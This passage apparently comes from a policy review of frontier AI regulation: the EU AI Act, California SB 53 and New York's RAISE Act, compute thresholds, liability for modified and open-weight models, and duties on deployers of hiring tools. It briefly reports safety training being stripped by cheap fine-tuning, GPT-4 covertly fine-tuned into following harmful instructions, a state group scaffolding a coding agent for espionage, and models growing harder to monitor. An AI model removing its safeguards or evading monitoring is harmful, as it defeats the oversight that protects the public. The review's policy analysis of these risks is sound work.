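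*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was asking for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. It had not publicly begun an evaluation, imposed a fine or ordered a withdrawal.

These cases may depend on whether the Act's exemption for research and testing before a model reaches the market applies. Lawyers quoted in the press argue that it does. According to OpenAI's technical report, a research model for internal use only had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face attack. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that such models fall outside the Act. Either way, no outside user asked for these attacks, so the cases are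 a poor test of whether scenarios and acceptance levels protect anyone from misuse, though they are a good test of whether the AI Office can get answers from a powerful company.

The AI Office also has few staff for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 when the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The advocacy group Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. In an open letter that Uuk describes, Pour Demain and others point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to check claims about training compute and test results. Companies that build on a model may help, because they see failures that the provider's own tests missed. The AI Office has opened a channel through which they can report the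 provider, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

### California, New York and Congress

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on public disclosure. A developer that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report when it releases the model. If the developer's annual revenue exceeds $500 million, it must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so it would not cover a thousand small frauds committed separately with the same model.

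New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 because Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes to align the two before signing the act in December 2025. The version the legislature first passed would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law has no such ban.

| | EU AI Act and Code | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Above 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations |
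| Company size | Any | Main duties above $500 million in revenue | Above $500 million in revenue |
| Who sets the acceptable risk | The provider, subject to challenge by the AI Office | The developer | The developer |
| First incident report | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
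| Start | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

In both states the developer decides what counts as too dangerous, and the authorities can act if it misleads the public or breaks its own rules. A company that follows a lax framework would probably comply with the law. The fines are also small for companies of this size, since $1 million is at most 0.2% of the revenue that triggers the main duties. California's law is clearer than the EU's about models used internally, though, because it requires large developers to send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from that use to the state.

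The rules on reporting incidents also have gaps. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of SB 53 with the AI Act by Gomez and colleagues (2026), who found no duty to report near misses and no way to combine related incidents that are each too small to report. These gaps matter when users cause the harm, because a provider may see many failed attempts at the same crime before one succeeds.

Members of Congress had proposed three major AI bills by 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, and none had become law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. This goes further than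 the EU, which requires providers to report their assessments but not to get permission. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

### Few other countries reach a model before release

Most governments have nothing comparable. Schwab and colleagues searched the official texts of twenty jurisdictions for four kinds of provision: duties to assess systemic risk, requirements to evaluate or verify models, bans with ways of detecting breaches, and duties to report serious incidents. Sixteen jurisdictions covered at least three of these areas and eleven covered all four, but only five had more than one provision in each. Almost no evaluation body had the power to act on what it found. Of the twenty jurisdictions, only the EU obliges developers to evaluate their models.

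The researchers recorded a gap only after a complete search, and they asked an outside expert to review their results for each jurisdiction, so the gaps are probably real. Their study is still a draft and doesn't cover defence or companies' voluntary commitments.

Where binding duties exist, they fall mostly on organisations that were already supervised, such as platforms and regulated firms. Three-quarters of the binding instruments don't define general-purpose AI. A bank regulator can use such a law to stop a bank from relying on a bad model, but not to make the model's provider test it before the bank, or a criminal, gets access.

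People in these countries might still benefit from the EU's rules, though Schwab and colleagues report disagreement about this. Some argue that a provider can sell the same model everywhere and prepare the extra paperwork only for Europe. Others argue that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, so making separate versions would cost more than using the European one worldwide. The first argument seems right about paperwork and the second about safety measures. A provider that trains a model to refuse to help with weapons will probably keep those refusals in the version it sells in Kenya, but a Kenyan regulator has no right to see the report the provider sent to Brussels.

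### What tests on a bare model miss

A provider tests the model it has, while users build things around it. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the term "non-model gains" for improvements in capability that don't come from the base model itself. They distinguish three sources:

- Inference gain comes from letting a model compute for longer, or make more attempts, on each task.
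- Systems gain comes from what someone adds afterwards, such as tools, fine-tuning for a narrow purpose, or a scaffold, which is software that breaks a job into steps and feeds them to one or more models.
- Asset gain comes from something the provider doesn't have, such as classified data or specialised hardware.

One cited example of systems gain is Big Sleep, which Google DeepMind built by connecting a language model to a code browser and a debugger. It was the first AI agent based on a language model to find a previously unknown security flaw. Developers other than the model's provider have also built systems that search for flaws automatically. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for a spying campaign. Building a scaffold costs little compared with training a model, and anyone can copy a good one once it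 is published.

Most providers try out scaffolds before release, but they have a few weeks and a fixed budget, while their users can keep trying for years. Asset gain is even harder to test for, because a company cannot test its model with data it has no access to, such as a government's secret data on pathogens. However, only the few people who hold such data could exploit it.

The inference examples are a bigger problem for a rule based on training compute than for tests. Goemans and colleagues describe a technique that let Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, match larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. Those larger models had already reached that level, so testers knew roughly what to expect. But by the rule of thumb, training a model with 4 billion parameters would take less than 10²⁴ operations even with 36 trillion tokens of data, which is well below the threshold for systemic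 risk.

Goemans and colleagues also consider the objection that the base model still limits what any scaffold can do. They concede that many of the impressive systems used models at or near the frontier, and they want model testing to continue alongside other measures. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, which would benefit if some of the responsibility moved to other companies. But the evidence about scaffolds doesn't depend on who collected it, and their first remedy still falls on providers. Providers would test what an attacker with given resources could get a model to do in a given time, instead of looking for the most it could ever do. They would repeat the tests after release whenever somebody published a technique that changed the results. The Code already moves in this direction by requiring signatories to match their testing to realistic attackers and keep their assessments up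 to date.

Goemans and colleagues also think that a company that turns a model into something much more capable, such as a specialised coding agent, should take on some of the provider's testing. The maker of a language-learning app wouldn't need to. It is hard to identify the much more capable products among many thousands, and ideally this would be done before an attacker finds them.

### Computing power as a first filter

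Ball and Ramakrishnan's complaint that training compute is a poor guide to danger gained support in December 2026. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high, so outsiders could easily have thought the models had used more than 10²⁶.

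In California and New York, a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations is not a "frontier model", however capable it is. SB 53 would not require Anthropic to publish a report before releasing such a model. Since Kaplan wrote "most", Anthropic has presumably trained at least one model above the line and would still need a framework for that one. Anthropic also publishes safety reports on models that no law requires it to cover, but another company could legally release a model below the line without a report. Whether a model falls below the line may depend on how operations are counted, because California includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in the total, and Kaplan's figures may not follow the legal definition.

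The EU is better protected for now because its threshold is 10²⁵ operations rather than 10²⁶, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. This advantage may not last. If the computing needed for a given ability fell by a factor of five each year, for example, a model that needs 9 × 10²⁵ operations in 2026 would need 1.8 × 10²⁵ in 2027 and about 3.6 × 10²⁴ in 2028, which is below the EU threshold too. By then it might no longer meet the EU's test, which compares models with the most advanced of their time, even though it would be just as useful to someone planning an attack.

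Supporters of thresholds treat computing power as a first filter and don't claim that it measures danger. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that the filter should pick out models that deserve a closer look, and that the closer look should determine the safeguards. Computing power suits this job because a provider knows the figure before training ends, whereas it learns a model's abilities only by building and testing it. The figure is also a single number that a regulator could check against a data centre's records. Using a threshold also spares the maker of a small translation model from hiring biologists to prove that its product is harmless.

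A filter of this kind can catch a harmless model, which leaves the provider with some paperwork and an argument with the regulator, or miss a dangerous one, which nobody then has to test. Since missing a dangerous model could do far more harm, the threshold should be low, and a regulator should be able to apply the duties to models below it. The EU's rules have both features, but California's law has neither. California's lawmakers did expect the definition to become outdated, and the state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change it.

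## Models that others modify or download

Once a provider has released a model, other companies may retrain it on their own data. If the provider has published the weights, anyone with enough computing power can do so without asking the provider. The law has to settle who is responsible for the altered model, since the original provider no longer controls it and the company or person who altered it (the modifier) may know little about how the provider built the original.

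### The one-third rule

The AI Act recognises that one company may turn another's general-purpose model into a new one, but it doesn't specify when that company becomes the new model's provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), this happens when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A modifier normally becomes a provider if its changes use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

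The Commission chose a fraction because the same change takes more computing power on a large model than on a small one. A fixed number would therefore catch minor changes to large models and miss major changes to small ones.

Suppose a provider trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which sets the threshold for a modifier to count as a provider at 10²⁵. A firm that fine-tunes the model with 1% of the original compute uses 3 × 10²³ operations, or 3% of that threshold. By this measure the firm is not a provider, even if its fine-tuning removes the safeguards. Yet 3 × 10²³ is three times the threshold for a newly trained model to count as general-purpose. A start-up that used this much compute to train a small model from scratch would have to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, but a firm that used it to alter a far more capable model would not.

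Modifiers often don't know how much computing power the original training took, because many providers don't publish the figure. If a modifier can't estimate it, the line becomes a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² for any other. In the example, this fallback is only a third of the true line, so a firm that used 5 × 10²⁴ operations would be a provider if the original company kept its figure secret, but not if the company published it.

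A modifier that exceeds the threshold has to document only what it changed, and its copyright policy and data summary cover only the data it added. But if the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, so the modifier must notify the Commission and take on all the Article 55 duties. The Commission's reason is that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. The Commission thinks few modifications are this large now and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

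### Small changes with large effects

A modifier with a good technique could make a model much more capable while staying far below the compute threshold. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites a study of techniques for improving finished models. Most of the techniques raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and many raised them more than a twentyfold increase would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

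Williams and colleagues report that researchers have also undone models' safety training at fairly low cost while largely preserving the models' abilities. Companies can weaken safeguards by accident when they fine-tune a model on ordinary, harmless data. For example, a company that trains a model on old CVs to build a hiring tool might weaken its safeguards against helping with weapons and never notice, because recruiters don't ask about weapons.

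The one-third figure may not exempt such modifiers from being treated as providers. In the guidelines, the figure is only indicative, and the test includes a significant change in systemic risk. The AI Office could argue that someone who removed the safeguards from a highly capable model had made such a change, however little compute it took. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", when they use more than a third of the original compute. Most firms will probably rely on this simpler version, though neither text binds the courts.

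If the modifier isn't a provider, someone else must be responsible for the change. According to *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who, but they imply that it is the original provider. A modifier that sells the altered model under its own name may be an exception. The provider must keep its documentation up to date, yet the Act doesn't require modifiers to tell it anything. Orrick advises providers to use contracts that require modifiers to report changes, allow audits and compensate the provider for fines. This can work with business customers, but people who download a model don't negotiate with the provider.

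It is also unclear whether successive changes count together. If they do, a firm that retrained its copy every month with 1% of the original compute would pass the one-third threshold in the 34th month. Orrick suggests that modifiers keep a running total.

In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose keeping a compute threshold but also having modifiers check systematically whether their changes introduce a risk or make an existing one worse. To trace faults afterwards, they suggest that investigators put the same questions to a stored copy of the base model. If a fine-tuned insurance chatbot gives discriminatory answers but the base model answers properly, the fault probably lies with the customisation. The method is less helpful when both companies contributed to the fault. If a modifier removes a model's refusals and the model then gives dangerous advice on chemistry,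 the comparison points to the modifier alone, even though the provider chose to train the model on the chemistry.

### Regulating modifiers, providers or neither

Any rule for those who modify models would apply to a very large group, including hobbyists, university researchers, multinational companies and some people who mean harm. Williams and colleagues cite a count of more than 900,000 models on Hugging Face, many of them apparently modified versions of others. The number of organisations using a single Microsoft service that lets customers modify OpenAI's models grew from more than 1,000 to more than 18,000 during 2023.

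The most direct approach is to put duties on modifiers themselves. A regulator could then act against a dangerous modification without waiting for the original provider, and well-meaning firms would know what was required of them. Even if modifiers only had to register, regulators would learn who was modifying what. But compliance costs burden small firms most, and these firms might leave the market or ignore the rules. Regulators would struggle to check thousands of firms. Many modifiers also couldn't detect the risk they had created, particularly if they reach the model only through the provider's servers.

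Lawmakers could instead require providers to plan for what others will do to their models. A provider might have to work out which modifications would make the risk unacceptable, leave a margin for them in its safety assessment and screen customers who want to fine-tune. This keeps the number of regulated companies small, and many providers already do some of it. But regulators would still have no power over the modifier, so a provider barred from training on certain data could set up a subsidiary to do it. Providers might also protect themselves by forbidding useful modifications or storing customers' conversations for long periods. And the controls can fail. In one study that Williams and colleagues cite, researchers covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's service until it followed harmful instructions.

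The lightest approach relies on voluntary guidance and tort law, under which people can sue those who carelessly harm them. Governments can issue guidance quickly and use it to try out future rules. Tort law penalises only harm that has happened, including kinds that lawmakers did not foresee. However, many small modifiers would never adopt the guidance, and a victim may find it hard to prove that a modification caused the harm.

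Williams and colleagues recommend guidance immediately and duties on providers to account for modification whenever a country regulates providers at all. They would add duties on modifiers only if harm from modified models persisted. They found surprisingly few verified cases of such harm, perhaps because news reports rarely mention whether somebody had altered the model. If duties on modifiers did prove necessary, a regulator would ask up to three questions:

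1. Does the law already regulate the original model? If not, its modifiers have no duties either.
2. Did the modifier significantly alter the safeguards, intentionally or knowingly? If so, it has duties.
3. If not, did it have some other reason to believe that the change could make the risk unacceptable? Signs would include a warning from the provider, a large improvement in a dangerous field and heavy use of computing power.

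A modifier subject to duties would register and explain its changes and the reasons for them. It would then have to show either that the risk was still acceptable or that it had dealt with the increase, for example by using the model only in a restricted environment.

The results differ sharply from those of the one-third rule. These are three hypothetical modifications of the model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations:

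| Modification | One-third figure | Williams and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| A hobbyist removes the refusals with 0.1% of the original compute | No duties | Duties, because the hobbyist knowingly altered the safeguards |
| A legal software firm trains the model on court judgments with 1% and weakens the refusals without realising | No duties | No duties, unless the firm had a warning or another reason for concern |
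| A company continues general training with 40% | Duties, including Article 55 | Duties if the company had reason to believe the risk could be unacceptable; the heavy compute is one sign |

The second approach seems better aimed at misuse because it covers the hobbyist. It is harder to apply, since a regulator has to prove what somebody knew instead of calculating compute. Somebody planning a crime wouldn't register, so the rule would matter more for people who publish altered models for others to use. They are easier to find and usually want others to know what they have changed.

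### When anyone can download the weights

The provider of a closed model keeps some control after release because people can reach the model only through the provider's servers. Anthropic, for example, screens requests for signs of hacking or biological weapons and can close accounts, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. A downloaded copy of an open-weight model comes with no such filter, and the provider can't take it back or correct it. If a fault turns up later, the provider can publish a better version, but nobody has to install it.

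Releasing a model's weights weakens several of the EU's instruments. The provider of an open-weight model with systemic risk must still assess and reduce the risk throughout the model's life, but after release it can do little except warn people. The AI Office can order a recall, but that won't delete copies on private computers. Most of the protection therefore has to come from what the provider does before release.

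Providers already need to test a version of a model with fewer safeguards to find out what it can do. If they plan to publish the weights, they also need to test what abilities an attacker could add, for instance by training the model on specialised material. Good safeguards can justify releasing a closed model that would be dangerous without them, but an open-weight model should pass these tests with its safeguards removed, unless there is strong evidence that they would withstand attempts to remove them.

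**Safeguards meant to survive modification** have poor evidence behind them so far. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, five of which had extra defences against modification. They tampered with each model in nine ways and searched for the settings that did the most damage. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. To exclude models that the tampering had simply broken, they kept only versions whose score on a general-knowledge test fell by no more than 10%.

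All 21 models, including those with extra defences, failed against at least one kind of tampering, each with a worst score above 0.74. The scores measure how readily a model answers more than how much it could help with a real attack, and small models may contain little dangerous knowledge. But an attacker needs only one method that works, so the worst score is the relevant one.

Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that developers of defences commonly reported withstanding thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile retraining, where each step is one small update to the model's weights. When other researchers attacked the defences, the best withstood only several hundred steps. Regulators should therefore give little weight to a provider's claim that its safeguards are permanent until outsiders have tried to remove them.

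**Filtering the training data.** A provider can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. An attacker who removes the model's refusals then gains less. This approach is promising for specialised knowledge such as methods in virology. *TamperBench* concentrated on refusals, so its results aren't evidence against filtering. But an attacker who has the missing material can train the model on it or paste it into a request. Filtering can also withhold facts that legitimate users, such as vaccine researchers, may want. It seems much less suited to preventing cyberattacks, because a model that writes and repairs software well has already learned most of what it needs to find flaws.

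In a staged release, the provider offers the model on its own servers first and publishes the weights some months later. In the meantime, it can watch for misuse, and companies that defend against attacks can prepare. The provider can reverse every stage before the last. It might also give the weights to verified researchers before anyone else, though each copy raises the chance of a leak. Staging helps little if a rival publishes an equally capable model during the wait. According to *Media Monitor*, open models trail the best closed ones by only a few months.

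### Sites that host models

Most people get open-weight models from a few large sites such as Hugging Face, which makes these sites attractive to regulate. The AI Act doesn't treat these sites as providers. According to the European Commission, a company that develops a model and uploads it to someone else's site remains the provider.

A lawmaker could require sites that host models to identify uploaders, label which model each version comes from and remove versions whose publishers have deliberately stripped out the safeguards. Hacker and Holweg propose a database of general-purpose models and their modifications, which would help with the labelling. But a site with hundreds of thousands of models can't test them all, so it would have to rely on descriptions, complaints and automated checks. People could also move a banned version to another site or share it directly. The duty would make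 stripped models harder to find for people with little skill or patience, but it wouldn't stop a determined attacker. Williams and colleagues leave the question of whether to regulate hosting sites to further research.

The largest open models need more computing power than most people own, so many users pay a company to run the model for them. That company can see their requests and close their accounts, much like the provider of a closed model. Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal to make hosts monitor for misuse is most useful here. It won't cover anyone who runs the model on their own machines, and the machines needed for a given level of ability tend to get cheaper.

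### The EU's open-source exemption

Under the AI Act, providers of some open models don't have to write technical documentation for the authorities, supply documentation to companies that build on the model or, if they are outside the EU, appoint a representative there. They must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, since people can learn little about either from the weights. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes the exemption as still in place after the Digital Omnibus, the law that amended the Act in July 2026.

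Publishing the weights is not enough to qualify. The European Commission requires all of the following:

- The licence lets anyone use, change and pass on the model, although it may contain proportionate safety restrictions.
- The provider publishes the weights, the model's architecture and information on how to use it.
- The provider makes no money from access to the model, whether by charging for it, showing advertisements or collecting personal data beyond what security requires.

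A research-only licence would fail, and so would one that requires large companies to pay. The provider may check who downloads the model, provided the checks don't discriminate unfairly. But since the licence must let people pass the model on, a verified user can legally give it to someone who would not have passed the check.

The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. A provider of an open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has the same duties as the provider of a closed one. The provider can contest the systemic-risk classification, but the Commission doesn't accept the model's safeguards as a reason to lift it. This is especially sensible for open models, because people can easily remove their safeguards.

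Below that limit, companies that build on an exempt model have no right to the provider's documentation. The maker of a hiring tool, for example, is free to inspect and test the model, which is roughly what Engler wanted, but it can't learn from the weights which applicants' CVs the provider trained on.

A provider can also avoid the EU's rules by clearly excluding its model from the EU market. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells the product there, that company becomes the model's provider. A small firm could therefore take on a developer's duties for a model it only downloaded.

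### Marginal risk

Even a dangerous open model may add little risk if attackers already have something as good. Researchers call this added risk marginal risk, which is the risk with the new model minus the risk from the tools already available. Regulators can use the concept to avoid blaming a model for information found in any library. Zhang and colleagues measured something close to marginal risk when they compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet.

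The risk that a new open model adds depends on what it is compared with. Suppose that 2% of novices could complete some dangerous task with the internet alone, 5% with the best open model already published and 6% with a new one. The new model adds four percentage points compared with the internet but only one compared with the older model. If ten companies in turn each publish a model that adds one point, each can truthfully call its contribution small, but the success rate rises from 5% to 15%. A regulator could avoid this by fixing the baseline at a particular date, or by limiting the total increase as well as the increase from each model.

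Closed models are also a poor baseline, because an attacker who uses one faces filters and may lose the account. Publishing the weights of an equally capable model removes those obstacles, even though it adds no new ability.

Companies make this argument when it serves their interests. In June 2026, a US export-control order aimed at specific AI models led to the shutdown of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Anthropic objected that the capability that prompted the order was widely available from other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Next Web points out that supporters of open-weight models made the same case a month later, arguing that restricting one kind of capable model takes it away only from people who follow the rules.

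### The dispute over open weights in 2026

The later case arose after the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones. Reports suggested that some US officials were considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes a letter in which Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of others urged Washington not to restrict open weights.

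Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 companies among the letter's signatories. According to the letter, relying only on closed models is not inherently safe, because they can "be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic that summer partly support this claim. But it is an argument for having some open models and doesn't show that any particular one is safe to publish.

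Supporters also argue that open models help defenders. Nvidia launched an alliance that month to promote them as "defensive assets, not liabilities", according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disputed this in a company statement. He worries that capable models could let an attacker quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while a defence would take years. The argument about defenders is stronger for software, where a company can use the same model to find and fix flaws in its own systems. Anthropic is doubtful even about software, and in late September it published a report warning that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, posed a major risk of cyberattacks because anyone could download and modify it.

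Other benefits have little to do with security. Businesses can run open models on their own machines and adapt them, usually at lower cost. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, cited in *Media Monitor*, thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they keep power from concentrating in a few hands. *Journal of Democracy*'s *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* presents them as a tool for activists against authoritarian governments. Such a government could press a company to close a dissident's account, but it can't revoke a downloaded file. An assessment of marginal risk doesn't count these benefits, so a regulator would have to weigh them separately.

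The companies have money at stake, and Axios observes that how a company earns its revenue helps predict its position. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, while Anthropic sells access to closed models and has never released an open one. The pattern isn't perfect. OpenAI and Google also sell closed models but signed the letter, though only after their absence had attracted attention.

Amodei opposes a ban on open models. He argues that it would stop legitimate American businesses from using them but would do nothing about criminals, who wouldn't obey it. He wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, replies that Anthropic's conditions would ban everything that makes open models good. That would be true if a model failed whenever people could remove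 its safeguards, since all 21 models in *TamperBench* would then fail. But a regulator could test what a model can do without its safeguards, and how much that adds to what attackers already have. Most models would probably pass, and only the most dangerous would have to stay closed.

No single country can enforce rules on open-weight models everywhere. Khawam argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control once they publish the weights. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and include China, and he thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons is possible because it would serve China's interests too. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source but also for keeping AI secure and controllable.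 The Chinese government has not yet decided how to balance these goals, according to Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

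## Duties on organisations that put a model to use

An organisation can put a general-purpose model to a risky use without altering it, as an employer does when it buys a hiring tool. The AI Act's definition of a deployer covers that employer but excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A person who asks a chat assistant for help with a weapon therefore has no duties under the Act, so other laws have to cover them.

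Suppose a small software firm builds a hiring tool on a model bought from another company and sells the tool to an employer that has 400 applicants for a job and will interview 20.

### Why a ranking tool is high-risk

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists high-risk uses. Its entry on recruitment (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) covers systems intended to target job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates. A listed system can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it has only a minor role, such as a narrow procedural task, and doesn't profile people.

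According to the European Commission's *Employment* page, exempt tools include those that schedule interviews, check a lawyer's bar membership or sort CVs into a database for recruiters to search. A tool that ranks candidates is high-risk. On this reading, the hiring tool would probably be exempt if it stopped after its first stage, extracting information from CVs, but it is high-risk because it also scores candidates and produces a shortlist.

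An employer can't avoid the classification by having a recruiter make the final decision. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* reports that, in the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement matters only as evidence that the software's own task is minor.

The Commission also counts systems that choose which social media users see a job advertisement. Ball and Ramakrishnan used a very similar case to ridicule the Texas bill HB 1709. The EU deliberately accepted this result, on the grounds that people can't apply for jobs they never hear about.

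### What the toolmaker owes

The software firm is the provider of the hiring tool, but not of the model inside it. Before selling the tool, the firm must assess the risks, look for bias in its data, write technical documentation and instructions, and build in automatic logs. It must also design the tool so that a person can oversee and overrule it.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that recruitment tools go through "internal control", in which the firm checks its own compliance with no outside body involved. The firm then declares that the tool complies, marks it accordingly and registers it in an EU database. After that, it must monitor how the tool performs and report serious incidents to the national authority. These include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so a ranking that illegally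 discriminates could count even if nobody is physically hurt.

Self-assessment is cheaper than certification, but it depends on the firm knowing what is good enough. The Act gives no figure for how accurate a CV ranking must be. Technical standards are meant to supply such details, and a firm that follows an officially published standard is legally presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers.

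### What the employer owes

The official text of the employer's duties is the European Commission's *Article 26*. The employer must:

- follow the toolmaker's instructions
- assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it
- use relevant and sufficiently representative input data, as far as it controls the data
- monitor the tool, and if following the instructions may create a risk, stop using it and tell the toolmaker and the national authority
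- keep the tool's logs for at least six months, as far as it controls them
- tell applicants that it is using the tool on them
- tell affected workers and their representatives before using such a tool in the workplace.

The requirement that human overseers have authority and support is the Act's main safeguard against rubber-stamping. A recruiter with one afternoon to read 400 applications has permission to overrule the software's ranking but no practical chance to do so. A regulator could reasonably treat that as a breach, although Article 26 doesn't specify how many applications anyone has to read. The logging duty may also be narrower in practice, because a toolmaker that runs the software on its own servers may hold all the logs, and the employer will need a contract to see them.

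A separate duty on staff training already applies to every deployer, whether or not the use is high-risk. Deployers used to have to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Since July 2026, they have only had to take measures to support staff learning. The European Union relaxed the duty because the stricter version burdened smaller firms in particular, according to the preamble of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

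**Rights assessments.** Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some deployers to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. They must describe how and how often they will use it, who may be affected, how it could harm them, who will oversee it and how people can complain. They must then send the results to the national authority.

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires fundamental rights impact assessments from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Ordinary private employers are exempt. The European Commission's *Recital 96* gives healthcare, education and housing as examples of public services. A public hospital that uses an AI tool to hire nurses would therefore need an assessment, and a private hospital probably would too, but a supermarket chain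 with ten times as many applicants wouldn't, even though applicants face much the same risk in each case. Governments may be able to close this gap, since *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum for public bodies and lets national authorities demand more.

### When the employer becomes the provider

Some employers skip the specialist tool and paste CVs into a general chat assistant. Article 25 deals with this. A company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of three things:

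1. It puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
2. It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
3. It changes the intended purpose of another system, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #7* (2024) gives the example of a company that uses someone else's chatbot for recruitment. The company takes on all of a provider's duties, including the risk assessment, the technical documentation and the declaration of compliance.

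The system's original supplier stops being its provider for that use but must help the new provider. Under amendments from July 2026, included in the European Commission's *Article 25*, this help covers technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The original supplier does not have to help if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

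An employer that uses AI for hiring would get help from the supplier in only a few cases. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a supplier that presents a chat assistant as suitable for everything and doesn't consistently exclude hiring is the provider of a high-risk system, and the employer is only a deployer. If the supplier clearly excludes hiring, the employer becomes the provider and the supplier can refuse to help. The duty to help matters mainly when the supplier has neither presented its product as suitable for everything nor excluded hiring, for example when a firm sorts CVs with software designed to sort customer complaints.

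A supplier can reasonably refuse to assist with a use it has forbidden. But an employer that ignores the ban then has the heaviest duties and the least information.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, extends the worry about unclear purposes to AI agents. An employer might tell an agent to fill a vacancy, and the agent might then search the applicants' social media and score them for risk without anyone at the company choosing that step. The Commission lists this as a high-risk use. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the Act tacitly relies on a system having clear boundaries when it is deployed and fairly stable risks afterwards, which is often untrue of agents.

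### What customers learn about the model

The toolmaker can't assess its product without knowing something about the model inside. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires the model's provider to give companies that build on it enough information to understand what the model can and can't do and to meet their own duties. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum, which falls well short of what a hiring tool needs:

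| What the toolmaker has to establish | What the minimum list contains |
|---|---|
| Whether the model is accurate enough to rank applicants | The tasks the provider intends the model to perform, but no test results |
| Whether it treats groups of applicants fairly | The type and origin of the training data and how the provider selected them, but no error rates by group |
| Whether the provider permits hiring tools | The usage policy and the licence |
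| Whether long CVs will fit | The format and maximum size of inputs |
| Whether the next update will shift the scores | The model's release date, but no advance warning of changes |

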